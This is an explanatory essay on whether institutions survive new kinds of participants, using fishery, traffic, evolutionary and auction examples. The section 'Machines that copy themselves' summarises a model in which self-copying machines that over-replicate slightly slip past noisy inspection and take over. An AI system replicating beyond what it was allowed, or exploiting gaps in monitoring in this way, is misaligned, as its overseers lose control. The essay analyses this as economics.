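# Do Institutions Still Work When New Kinds of Actors Join the Game?

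## What the designer of an institution holds fixed

Economists and political scientists use "institution" to mean a set of rules, with the means of applying them, that shapes how people or organisations deal with one another. Auctions, elections, fishing quotas and courts are all examples. Whoever designs an institution has to make assumptions about how many participants there will be, what they can do, what they want and what happens to them if they cheat. These assumptions may hold for decades, but they can also become outdated in a season, when an outside fleet sails into a bay that only villagers used to fish, or when AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction) start bidding in a market designed for human traders. Whether the old rules still work after such an arrival depends on which of the assumptions they relied on.

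Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, supplies most of the vocabulary for this question. Hurwicz won a Nobel prize for the theory of designing rules. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), described the aim as treating institutions in economic models as unknowns to solve for, where many models had taken them as given.

### A fishery with a catch limit

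Ten boats fish from one harbour, and the harbour authority allows each boat a fixed catch per season. The captains are the players, and each has two strategies, to keep to the limit or to exceed it. A payoff is the value that a player places on the result, which here is the season's profit. When all ten captains keep to the limit, each earns 300. A captain who exceeds it earns 100 more but thins the stock, which reduces the profit of each of the other nine by 20.

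Suppose nobody enforces the limit. A captain who exceeds it can earn 400 instead of 300 if the other nine comply, and 220 instead of 120 if they all exceed it too. Exceeding the limit earns a captain an extra 100 whatever the others do, so it is a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other no matter what the others choose. All ten captains therefore exceed the limit and earn 220 each, although each would have earned 300 if all had complied.

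The result is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) point out in *Implementation Theory* that a player with a dominant strategy need not predict what anyone else will do, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player responds to a prediction about the others, and those predictions are correct. An unfamiliar participant can make such predictions wrong without breaking any rule.

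Now the authority adds a fine of 600 for any boat that its warden finds over the limit. The permitted and forbidden catches and their consequences (fish kept, fine paid) make up the game form, which economists also call a mechanism. A game form becomes a game once it includes how each participant values the outcomes. Two harbours with the same rules can therefore play different games, because their captains want different things. Hurwicz illustrated the difference between outcomes and payoffs with the American presidential election of 2000: George W. Bush's victory was the outcome, and how each participant felt about it was the payoff. Legislators can change a game form directly, but they can influence payoffs only through it.

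Under many rules, participants report something, such as a ranking of candidates or the most they would pay for a painting. Such a rule is strategy-proof if reporting the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone.

### The legal game and the true game

Captains may lawfully land any catch up to the limit. Because fish sell, each captain lands exactly the limit, and none would gain by switching to another lawful catch. Compliance is therefore a Nash equilibrium among lawful catches. Such an equilibrium is sometimes called self-enforcing because, by definition, nobody profits from leaving it.

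Hurwicz rejected that claim because it assumes that players consider only the strategies the rules permit, which he called the legal ones. But a captain can also land fish at night, falsify the logbook or bribe the warden. Hurwicz called the game that includes every feasible action, lawful or not, the true game. A combination of strategies can be an equilibrium of the legal game but not of the true one, because a player may gain by breaking the rules. The claim also assumes that someone will carry out what the rules prescribe, such as weighing the fish and collecting the fines. Hurwicz's example was Social Security, where an agency must find the money, verify who is entitled to a payment and work out how much. He used "implementation" for all of this and "enforcement" for the narrower job of making illegal strategies unattractive, so a scheme can fail at implementation even if nobody cheats.

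Under a strict standard, every illegal strategy must be worse for every player than some legal one. Hurwicz thought a somewhat weaker standard was more reasonable, because a normally law-abiding person may do badly by obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it.

In the fishery the test comes down to comparing two sums. Let g be the gain from cheating, q the chance that the warden detects it, and F the fine. Cheating changes a captain's expected profit by g − qF, so the fine deters a captain who cares only about expected profit if

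g ≤ qF.

The warden boards two of the ten boats each season, chosen by lot, so q = 0.2. With F = 600, the expected fine is 120, which exceeds the gain of 100, so captains comply. If the warden's budget shrinks and he boards only one boat, q falls to 0.1 and the expected fine to 60, so cheating earns a captain 40 more than complying.

| A captain's choice | Expected profit if the nine others comply | Expected profit if the nine others cheat |
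|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limit | 300 | 120 |
| Exceed it, no fine | 400 | 220 |
| Exceed it, fine of 600, q = 0.2 | 280 | 100 |
| Exceed it, fine of 600, q = 0.1 | 340 | 160 |

With q = 0.2 compliance is dominant, so the fishery meets even the strict standard. With q = 0.1 cheating is dominant again, and if all ten captains cheat, each expects 160, less than the 220 they would have had with no fine. Weak enforcement is therefore worse for the captains than none, because they still ruin the stock and also pay fines.

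q can also fall without a budget cut. If ten more boats join the fleet and the warden still boards two, the chance of inspection falls to two in twenty. The limit then stops deterring the old captains as well as the new ones, even though the written rules haven't changed and the newcomers are no greedier than anyone else. With a gain of 100 and a fine of 600, q must be at least one in six, which for twenty boats means four boardings a season (three would give 0.15 and an expected fine of 90). The authority could instead keep two boardings and raise the fine to 1,000, but that works only on captains who have 1,000 to lose. A captain whose boat and savings come to 500 faces an expected loss of 50, however large the official fine is.

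A designer can forbid only the moves that someone has thought of. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, a working draft, picture all physically possible play as a branching tree and define an institution as the tree that remains after some branches are removed. Breaking a rule means taking one of the removed branches, but a branch nobody knew about is still in the tree. If a factory ship arrives that processes and sells its catch at sea, a limit on landings does not apply to it, because it lands nothing in the harbour. Under Hurwicz's division of feasible strategies into legal and illegal ones, the ship's conduct is legal simply because nobody thought to forbid it, so raising F has no effect on it.

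### Rules of a game, or an equilibrium of a larger one

So far we have treated the limit and the fine as rules that an authority imposes on captains. The economic historian Douglass North made this view of institutions standard. He defined them as the rules of the game in a society, the constraints that people have devised. Hurwicz's formal definition of an institution as a family of game forms fits this view. On this view, the analyst takes the rules as fixed, assigns preferences to the participants and works out what they will do.

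Shepsle (2016) had himself studied institutions by taking their rules as given, and *The Rules of the Game* lists what that approach leaves out. It explains little about where the rules came from or why they last, and it makes no allowance for disobedience. His evidence comes from the United States Congress, which writes its own rules and so has nobody above it to enforce them. In several episodes, a majority backed a presiding officer who departed from the rules, which had held only as long as a majority accepted them.

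On the rival account, an institution is itself an equilibrium of a larger game in which players can also ignore or replace the rules. Schotter, in *The Economic Theory of Social Institutions*, regarded institutions as regularities of behaviour that people tacitly create to deal with recurring problems. The political scientist Randall Calvert, whom Shepsle quotes, required that nearly everyone find it rational to follow the institution's prescriptions almost always, provided that nearly everyone else does.

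This account helps explain driving, which is governed by what drivers expect of each other and of the police. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, observe that Americans keep to the right because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same. A law that sent women to the right and men to the left could be written, but it would fail because the expectations it created would give nobody a reason to obey it. They also cite the 65 mph speed limit on Massachusetts highways, which drivers widely ignore. The police sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68.

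The fishery works the same way if the warden stops drawing lots and relies mainly on tip-offs. Suppose his own patrols give a 2 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and each other crew that keeps to the limit and reports what it sees adds 2 percentage points. With nine honest colleagues, a captain faces q = 0.2 and an expected fine of 120, so he complies. If all the others cheat and therefore keep quiet, q is 0.02 and the expected fine is 12, so he cheats too. Universal compliance and universal cheating are both equilibria under the same limit and the same fine. Hurwicz's more lenient standard allows for this situation, in which a captain does better by obeying if the others obey.

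Then two of the ten crews sell their boats to outsiders who always keep to the limit but never report anyone. Each remaining old crew now has seven colleagues who report instead of nine. For an old crew, q falls to 0.16 and the expected fine to 96, just under the gain of 100, so the old crews start to cheat. As they do, they stop reporting, and q drops towards 0.02 for everybody. Eventually even the outsiders would profit from cheating.

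Someone who thinks of institutions as rules will add the two outsiders to the game, with their preferences and possible moves, and check whether the limit still yields the catch the authority wanted. It does, because the outsiders obey it. Someone who thinks of institutions as equilibria will ask why people had kept to the limit, and will find that they did so because each boat had nine watchers, one or two of whom were lost in the sale. On this view, a newcomer changes the conditions that made it worthwhile for everyone else to comply. It can do this without breaking any rule, and the first violations may come from the oldest members.

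Greif and Kingston list the conditions that make the threat of punishment work. Those who punish must learn whom to punish and when, and have the means and a motive to do it. The offender must be unable to escape. To last, an institution must also pass its beliefs and norms on to newcomers. Any of these conditions can fail when new kinds of actors join. Some can also weaken through slow changes that the institution itself causes, which Greif and the political scientist David Laitin call quasi-parameters.

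The two accounts are less opposed than they appear. Carmona (2002), in *On the Notion of Social Institutions*, proposes that an institution looks like a rule to the people inside it and like a set of strategies to the analyst outside. He also reports Hurwicz's view that the approaches do not contradict each other, because one models institutions that grow out of repeated dealings and the other models institutions that somebody introduces from outside. Greif and Kingston treat the two accounts as complements and think the rules account works best where enforcement is transparent and reliable enough to take for granted.

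When a newcomer arrives, testing the rules against it is usually enough if a paid warden does the enforcing and his effort does not depend on the fleet. If the participants enforce the rules themselves, the institution can pass this test and still be failing. Even the paid warden is a player with his own true game, which is the old problem of who guards the guardians.

### What a design takes as given

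The terms g, q and F describe properties of the participants as well as the rules. The table lists eight features that the harbour authority took as given and, for each one, a new arrival that would make that assumption false.

| Feature | What the fishery's rules presuppose | An arrival that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Ten boats, so that two boardings give q = 0.2 and ten full catches leave enough fish to breed | A second fleet of ten |
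| Moves | Captains bring their fish ashore, where the warden can weigh it | A factory ship that sells at sea |
| Aims | Captains want profit, so a fine weighs with them | A captain whom a rival port pays to ruin the stock |
| Reliability | A captain who means to keep to the limit manages to | A boat whose faulty scales under-record every catch |
| Identity | One boat has one owner, whom the warden will know again | An owner who registers each boat under a new company every season |
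| Costs | An extra trip costs fuel and a night's sleep, which keeps g near 100 | A crewless boat for which the same trip brings in 130 |
| Learning and committing | Captains judge one another by past seasons and cannot bind themselves in advance | Captains who hand the decision to software that the others can inspect |
| Exposure to punishment | A captain has a boat and savings that a court can seize | A company with no assets and a leased boat |

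For some of these new actors, the gain from cheating simply exceeds the expected fine. The crewless boat gains 130 from cheating against an expected fine of 120, so a slightly larger fine would make cheating unprofitable. The saboteur is harder to deter, because the rival port may pay more than any fine the authority would consider setting. The captain of the boat with faulty scales is not choosing to cheat, so the size of the fine relative to the gain is irrelevant.

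Designers hold things fixed because they can achieve very little otherwise. In the standard formulation that Maskin and Sjostrom survey, a planner wants rules whose equilibria give the right outcome in every possible "state of the world". In an economic problem, a state consists of each agent's preferences, endowments and technology. The task is easier when the planner has to allow for fewer states. If each extra unit of money is worth the same to a participant whatever else happens, there are strategy-proof rules for decisions such as whether to build a bridge, although the payments they require do not generally balance. But if voters may rank candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only strategy-proof voting rule is one that lets a single voter dictate the result.

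So the arrival of an unforeseen participant can be a state of the world that the planner had ruled out, and ruling it out may have made good rules possible. Jean-Charles de Borda knew that insincere voters could manipulate his voting method, which gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. Maskin and Sjostrom recall that he intended it only for "honest men". A state of the world explicitly includes participants' aims, so a planner must decide which aims to allow for. Planners give less scrutiny to the number and identity of participants, because the basic formulation begins with a given list of agents and doesn't prompt them to ask whether two names on it belong to the same person.

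### Obeyed, effective, wanted

When people complain that an institution no longer works, they may mean one of three problems, each of which needs a different fix. Participants may be disobeying the rules, obeying the rules may no longer produce the intended outcome, or people may no longer want that outcome.

Obedience to a rule and the rule's intended effect can each occur without the other. If the second fleet of ten arrives and all twenty captains keep to their limits, the catch will be twice what the authority planned for, and the stock will collapse without a single violation. Doubling the fine would accomplish nothing, because the captains are already obeying. Halving each boat's limit would restore the planned catch, but it would probably also raise the gain from cheating, so the authority would have to check g ≤ qF again.

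Shepsle describes the opposite case in detail, from the United States House of Representatives. In 1890 the House's practice was to count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for doing business, only members who answered when the clerk called their names. The Republican majority was too thin to reach a quorum alone, so Democrats blocked business by sitting silently in the chamber. On 30 January a vote on whether to take up a disputed election stood at 161 in favour and 2 against, with 165 Democrats present and silent. Members had followed the practice, but the House could not act. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, then told the clerk to record the silent members as present, although the standing rules gave him no authority to do so. A majority supported him, and on 14 February the House wrote his method into its rules. Reed's breach of the practice got the institution working again. An institution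 works if it still produces the outcomes it was set up to produce, so counting violations is a poor way to measure whether it works.

The formula g ≤ qF does not cover whether people still want the outcome. Hurwicz thought that the chance of implementing a scheme depends on its goal and on people's attitudes to the likely results, and he offered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a possible example of a scheme that its society could not carry out. Newcomers can change those attitudes too, when they are numerous enough to have a say. If the harbour town comes to live from visiting anglers, who want a sea full of large fish, then a limit that holds the stock at the level best for ten working boats no longer produces the outcome the town wants, even if the warden enforces it perfectly.

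## When an equilibrium survives new moves and new players

Suppose a buyer's ship anchors outside the harbour and takes fish directly from the boats. The warden weighs only what the captains land, so they can now sell fish at sea without having it weighed, a move the authority did not consider when it set the fine of 600. The payoffs from the old moves are unchanged, so no captain has a new reason to switch among them. Compliance therefore remains a Nash equilibrium if and only if a captain whose nine colleagues comply would earn no more by selling at sea than by complying.

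The general test has the same form. Let s be the old equilibrium, s₋ᵢ what everyone except player i does in it, and t a strategy that player i has just acquired. The equilibrium survives if, for every such player and strategy,

uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(s),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. How t would perform against any other behaviour is irrelevant. A compliant captain earns 300. If the ship pays so little that selling extra fish to it loses him 10, he would earn 290 and compliance survives. If he gains 70, he would earn 370 and it does not.

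Passing the test shows only that the old equilibrium is still possible, because the new move may have created others. Suppose the ship pays more when it fills its hold, so that each seller gains 10k − 20 when k captains sell. As before, each captain who overfishes costs every other captain 20. A lone seller earns 290 instead of 300, so compliance passes the test. But if all ten sell, each earns 300 + 80 − 180 = 200, and a captain who went back to the limit would earn only 120. Universal selling is therefore a second equilibrium, which leaves each captain 100 worse off than the first. The fleet could reach it quite easily, because once two captains are selling, a third gains 10 by joining them, a fourth gains 20, and so on.

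### Moves that nobody would want to make

A move is strictly dominated if the player has another move that earns more whatever the others do. No player uses such a move in a Nash equilibrium, so adding one to a game played once leaves the equilibria unchanged. But if the same participants meet again, a newcomer's self-damaging options can't be ignored.

In the fishery without a warden, all ten captains exceed the limit and earn 220 each. Suppose they can now also dump, which means landing all they can and selling it at a throwaway price. Dumping reduces each colleague's profit by 30, compared with 20 for exceeding the limit. But it always earns the captain who does it 50 less than exceeding the limit would, so nobody would dump in a single season.

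Suppose the season repeats indefinitely and each captain gives next season half the weight of this one (a discount factor of 0.5). Complying forever is worth 300 + 150 + 75 and so on, or 600 in total. Without dumping, the worst the others can do to a cheat is exceed the limit in every later season. He then gets 400 now and 220 in each later season, which is worth 620 after discounting, so universal compliance is not an equilibrium.

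With dumping, the captains can respond to any breach by all dumping for one season and then returning to the limit. Each of the ten earns 80 in the dumping season. Cheating is then worth 400 + 40 + 150 = 590, less than 600. The captains also have reason to carry out the threat. One who exceeds the limit instead of dumping gets 130 rather than 80 that season, but if his refusal triggers another dumping season, his total is 320 rather than 380.

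In this example, the dominated move saves a catch limit. But conditional punishment can just as well support sellers' agreement to keep prices high. A regulator who dismisses a newcomer's option because no sensible player would use it may therefore miss how it changes everyone else's incentives.

### A free road that slows everyone down

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example of a harmful new move. In the usual numerical version, 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end point through either town A or town B. The road from the start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to the end always takes 45. The road from the start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to the end takes T/100. The drivers split evenly, and each needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

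Then the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver who goes from the start to A, across the link and on from B needs about 40 minutes if the others keep to their old routes, so the old equilibrium fails the best-reply test. Other drivers follow, and both congestible roads fill up. When all 4,000 use the link, each needs 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody goes back to an old route, because that would take 85 minutes.

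Taking the link is a strictly dominant choice because a congestible road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, while the alternative always takes 45. Like the captains without a warden, each driver makes the individually better choice and all end up worse off. On his page about the problem, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess writes that the result is merely counterintuitive, not a real paradox, and that the mathematical explanation is the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

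If travel times rise linearly with traffic, as they do here, an extra link can raise the total equilibrium time by at most a third. In this example the increase is 23 per cent, and closing the link is enough to undo it. Stuttgart's traffic is said to have improved only after the city closed a newly built stretch of road, and Seoul's sped up after the city removed an expressway. Such cases are weaker evidence than they look, because some people stop making the trip when a road disappears, which would also reduce traffic.

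Whether the link does harm depends on how many people drive. With 2,000 drivers, the trip takes 55 minutes without the link and 40 with it. The times are equal at 3,000 drivers, and above that the link slows everyone down. A town with 2,000 drivers would be right to build the link but could regret it once enough newcomers moved in, even though the roads and everyone's aims had stayed the same.

### More boats under the same rule

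Checking whether an equilibrium survives takes more work when a player is added than when a move is added. The old equilibrium does not specify what the new player does, so one must first work out how that player will act and then check whether the existing players' strategies are still best replies. Even if they are, the outcome may have changed.

A harbour has ten boats and a fishing ground that can sustain a catch of 100 tonnes. It could limit fishing with a quota, which lets each boat land 10 tonnes, or with a cap, which closes the season once the fleet has landed 100 tonnes. With ten boats, the two rules can produce the same catch. If five more boats arrive and everyone obeys the rules, the quota allows a catch of 150 tonnes, while the cap still limits it to 100.

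| | Ten boats | Fifteen boats |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 10 tonnes per boat | 100 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Cap of 100 tonnes on the fleet | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Average catch per boat under the cap | 10 tonnes | 6.7 tonnes |

The quota fails even though nobody violates it, as the catch limit does when the second fleet of ten arrives. Its author arrived at 10 by dividing 100 by the number of boats, but didn't include the number of boats in the rule. The cap sets the intended total directly, so it works for a fleet of any size, provided the authority can add up landings quickly enough to close the season on time.

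The cap does not protect the captains' incomes. Under it, every tonne one boat lands leaves less for the others, so each captain's best reply is to fish faster than the rest. With fifteen boats, the race is tighter and the season shorter, and captains may spend their former profits on bigger engines. The authority can avoid the race by adding one line to the rule that gives each boat an equal share of the 100 tonnes and recalculates the shares whenever a boat joins. But with fifteen boats each share falls to 6.7 tonnes, so the old captains have a reason to oppose new entrants.

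### Stability against rare mutants

Both the best-reply test and the comparison of rules start from a particular arrival. Biologists needed a test against arrivals in general, since mutation supplies new behaviour all the time. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy. Picture a large population whose members meet in random pairs, nearly all playing strategy x, and a few mutants playing y. Write u(y, x) for what y earns against x. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, either

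u(x, x) > u(y, x),

or u(x, x) = u(y, x) and u(x, y) > u(y, y).

The first line is a strict version of the best-reply test. The second line covers ties. If a mutant does as well against residents as residents do, it must do worse against mutants than residents do, so that its numbers fall again if they rise by chance.

This standard is demanding, but it covers only mutants that are rare and that come from a given list. Captains who sell to the buyer's ship lose money when they are one in ten and make money when they are three in ten, so a practice that resists every lone deviant can still give way to a small group arriving together. The list matters because a strategy that is stable within one set of behaviours may not be stable within a larger one. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, a review of the theory, includes a set of possible behaviours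 in the definition, along with a measure of success and a stability condition. Modellers choose that set. According to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, the traditional approach begins by defining the strategies, often as few as three.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. In one round, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defection is dominant, because it gives a player more whatever the other does. If the same pair plays ten rounds on average, without knowing which will be the last, a player can use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's previous move. Tit-for-tat won a tournament of computer programs run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who argued that reciprocal strategies like it are evolutionarily stable.

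Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, contradicted him. Their result covers every strategy that leaves nothing to chance, including unconditional defection. Tit-for-tat's weakness shows why. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each over ten rounds. A defector playing against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, so he cannot invade. But a player who always cooperates also earns 30 against tit-for-tat. The two strategies look the same while everyone is cooperating, so unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance. A defector earns 50 against each of them. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, defectors earn over 30 on average and spread.

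García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. They report that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded this way, with a harmless mutant making it possible for another to enter that could not have entered alone. In their simulations, populations move back and forth between cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, and they argue that the way new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than the players' sophistication does. The harmless mutant resembles the outsiders who bought boats in the harbour, kept to the limit and never reported anyone.

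The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak replied that Axelrod's claim and Boyd and Lorberbaum's are compatible because they concern different kinds of stability. If a strategy only has to do at least as well as any rare mutant, with ties allowed, then infinitely many strategies qualify. Bendor and Swistak also compared how large a share of the population a strategy needs to withstand invasion. Under a standard model of evolution, strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share, and pure defection needs the largest. This seems hard to reconcile with García and van Veelen's view that no equilibrium is fundamentally more stable than another, mostly because the measures of stability differ. Bendor and Swistak measured how large an invasion a strategy can absorb. An indirect invasion proceeds by steps that meet no resistance, so a high tolerance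 for invaders may delay it but cannot rule it out.

The negative result also depends on players never making mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of error and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history. When somebody defects by accident, a player who retaliates behaves differently from one who always cooperates, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread unnoticed. This is an argument for institutions to test occasionally whether participants still respond to a breach, even in years without one.

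### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) applies evolutionary stability to a market. In the model, firms run machines on a fixed supply of electricity. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but its software determines how its output is used. A machine of type h uses the first h units of output to copy itself, including its software, and turns the rest into consumption goods for people. The efficient type has h = 1, so it only replaces itself once. Then a copying error produces a few machines with a slightly higher h. These machines can take over without being designed to and without any motive, because they make more copies of themselves.

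What happens next depends on whether buyers can tell the machines apart. If they can, each type can have its own price, and the mutants, which copy too much, can be worthless. A firm that owns a mutant would then lose money by giving it enough electricity for more than one copy, so the mutants do not outgrow the rest. But the model also has an equilibrium in which every type sells for the same price, and there the mutants spread even though buyers can identify them.

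If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, every machine gets the same electricity. A mutant with h = 1.01 leaves 1.01 copies for every one an efficient machine leaves, so its share of the stock keeps growing. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, calls this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. According to that theorem, a competitive market under standard conditions leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

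In the middle case, buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine's producer made. Ely and Szentes prove that any noise, however small, makes the efficient equilibrium unstable. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose readings err by up to 0.1 either way, with large errors rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution). Efficient machines then give readings between 0.9 and 1.1. A mutant with h = 1.01 gives a reading above 1.1 only one time in 200. Even if the market scraps all its copies whenever that happens, the mutants multiply by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, in each generation. A mutant with h = 1.05 would exceed the range one time in eight, and its line would die out. For small deviations, the advantage in copying is proportional to the deviation, while the chance of detection is proportional to its square, so a mutant that deviates little enough always gains more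 than it loses.

The theorem identifies which equilibrium is stable but not how fast the population changes. In the example, the mutants need about 140 generations to double relative to the efficient machines. If readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-growing mutant would need about 14,000 generations. Somebody might rewrite the software before then, but the model excludes this because people in it can only unplug machines, not edit them.

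The proof also requires the probability of an error to fall smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the mutant with h = 1.01 would exceed the range one time in twenty, and scrapping its copies when it did would shrink its line by 4 per cent a generation. To protect the efficient machines, inspection has to catch small deviations at a rate that rises at least as fast as what they gain, but it need not be perfect.

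### When play reveals new moves

Every test so far requires someone to know which strategies are on the list. In a standard game, all players know all the moves. Economists have also developed games with unawareness, in which each player has their own, possibly incomplete, picture of the game. Being unaware of a move is different from being uncertain about it. A captain who is unsure whether a buyer's ship will come can assign the event a probability and prepare for it, but a captain who has never thought of selling at sea can do neither.

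The economist Burkhard Schipper, who has worked on such games, points out that their equilibria may not last. Players at an equilibrium have normally learned what the others do, and they carry on. But play can reveal a move that some of them had not conceived of, and they are then playing a different game. Suppose that one captain knows about the ship and gains 70 by selling to it, while the other nine believe that every boat must land its catch. Compliance is an equilibrium in the game as the nine see it, and in the first season they comply. Then they see him alongside the ship. Next season all ten know the move, compliance is not a best reply for any of them, and the nine change their conduct even though the option to sell to the ship already existed the year before.

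Schipper therefore studies the whole sequence of rounds, in which play in one round determines which game the players believe they are in at the start of the next. In a game with finitely many moves, the discoveries must eventually stop. The players then reach a game in which they learn nothing new from how they play, and an equilibrium in which what they observe confirms what they believe.

Such a resting point does not require anyone to know the full game. If selling at sea loses 10, the captain who knows about it never does it, and his colleagues never learn that it exists. The harbour can go on like this for decades. When cheaper fuel makes the move profitable, he sells at sea, and the others learn of it just as it has become worth copying. A newcomer who brings the idea from another port has the same effect, even if it leaves after a single sale. The authority learns of the move when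 the fleet does, so how many captains copy it before the rule changes depends on how quickly the authority acts.

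## Participants who want or believe something unexpected

A newcomer can disrupt an institution using only moves the designer foresaw, because it has different goals from the other participants or different expectations about how they will behave. Auctions are a good example because theory predicts exactly what each participant will bid.

Suppose the harbour authority auctions a berth to two captains. Each knows what the berth is worth to him on a scale from 0 to 1, and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays what he bid. In equilibrium, each captain bids half his value. If one captain does this, his bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b by the other wins with probability 2b. If the other captain has value v, his expected profit is 2b(v − b), which is largest when b = v/2. Since both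 bid half their values, the berth always goes to the captain who values it more.

Then one captain sells his boat to a company whose bidding software has a single instruction, to win whenever the price is no more than the berth is worth to the company, so it bids that full value. If the berth is worth 0.5 to the company and 0.8 to the remaining captain, the company bids 0.5 and the captain bids 0.4. The company wins the berth even though the captain values it more.

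The captain has no reason to change his bid even after he learns how the software works. The company's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a bid of b now wins with probability b, and his expected profit, b(v − b), is still largest at b = v/2. He keeps bidding 0.4, and that profit falls from 0.32 to 0.16. Across all possible values, the berth goes to the bidder who values it less one time in four, but the authority's average revenue rises from 0.33 to 0.54. So whether the auction still works depends on whether the authority set it up to find the best user or to raise money.

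An unexpected belief can also let the bidder with the lower value win. In equilibrium, each of n bidders offers (n − 1)/n of their value, which is half with two bidders and two-thirds with three. A newcomer with a value of 0.7 who wrongly thinks that a third captain is bidding will offer about 0.47 and beat the captain with a value of 0.8, who offers 0.40.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. If the captain bids more than 0.8, he changes the result only when the rival's bid lies between 0.8 and his own, and then he pays more than the berth is worth to him. If he bids less than 0.8, he can only lose a berth he could have had at a profit. Against the company's bid of 0.5, he bids 0.8, wins and pays 0.5. His expected profit before he knows the rival's bid is 0.32, the same as in the first-price auction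 before the company arrived.

Under the second-price rule, the captain can't do better than bid his true value, but rivals can still reduce his profit. A rival who guesses that he values the berth at 0.8 and wants to hurt him can bid 0.79, which leaves him a profit of 0.01. A reckless rival can bid 0.9 for a berth worth 0.5 to it, win, and pay 0.8, so the berth again goes to a user who values it less.

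### Rules that do not rely on beliefs

Bidding half one's value is right only if both captains agree on how many bidders there are and how their values are distributed, and each knows that the other agrees. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson argued that game theory would become more useful in practice as it relied less on common knowledge. Economists have taken this to mean that designers should write rules that don't depend on detailed assumptions about what participants believe.

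Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris made the demand precise in 2005. In the usual model, two captains with the same value also hold the same beliefs about their rivals. Bergemann and Morris separated a participant's beliefs from his payoff type, which is the private information that affects what the outcomes are worth. His beliefs concern the others' payoff types, what they believe about his, and so on. A rule is robust in their sense if it has an equilibrium with the right outcome whatever beliefs accompany the payoff types.

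They showed that an ex post equilibrium guarantees this. In such an equilibrium, no participant would want to change his action even after learning everyone's private information, as long as the others keep to their equilibrium strategies. For a large class of problems, including those with exactly one right outcome for each combination of payoff types, no weaker condition is enough.

A dominant strategy is best whatever the other participants do, so it does not need the proviso about them. If all participants know their own values and the rule has them report only those values, the two standards coincide, because any report a rival makes would be true for a participant with those values. The standards differ when one participant's information affects what the outcome is worth to another.

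Suppose the authority sells a licence for a new fishing ground that two captains have surveyed separately. To each captain, the licence is worth his own reading plus half the other's. The captain who reports the higher reading wins and pays one and a half times the lower report. If the true readings are 60 and 20 and both captains report honestly, the first wins a licence worth 70 and pays 30. Honest reporting is an ex post equilibrium because, if both report honestly, the winner's profit is his own reading minus the other's, which is positive exactly when his reading is higher. But if the second captain reports 50 instead of 20, the first pays 75 for a licence still worth 70. He would have done better to report less than 50 and lose, so honesty is not a dominant strategy.

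An ex post equilibrium therefore protects a rule against newcomers with unusual beliefs, as long as they follow their equilibrium strategies. Dominant strategies also remain the best choice for the other participants when newcomers bid out of malice or by mistake. The licence auction protects only against unusual beliefs.

### The price of robustness

Strategy-proofness requires the greatest sacrifice in voting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more candidates, a strategy-proof rule generally requires a dictator. Under other rules, voters can sometimes gain by ranking candidates dishonestly, as Borda's points method shows. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for first place down to 1 for last. Two voters prefer A, B, C, D, in that order, and the third prefers B, A, C, D. If all are honest, A beats B by 11 points to 10. If the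 third voter moves A to the bottom, B wins by 10 to 9. If the other two respond by moving B to the bottom, A ties with C, whom all three voters honestly rank third.

A planner who requires only Nash equilibrium can achieve much more. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a rule in which at least three participants each report the whole state of the world, including everyone else's preferences, and the planner ignores a single dissenter. Since nobody can change the result alone, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, but also for everyone to tell the same lie. The rule also assumes that participants know one another's preferences, and this assumption is the first to fail when a stranger joins.

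In 2006 Philippe Jehiel and three co-authors studied settings where each participant has at least two separate pieces of information that matter to others. They proved that in nearly all of these settings, a rule that involves no randomness can have an ex post equilibrium only if it chooses the same outcome whatever people report.

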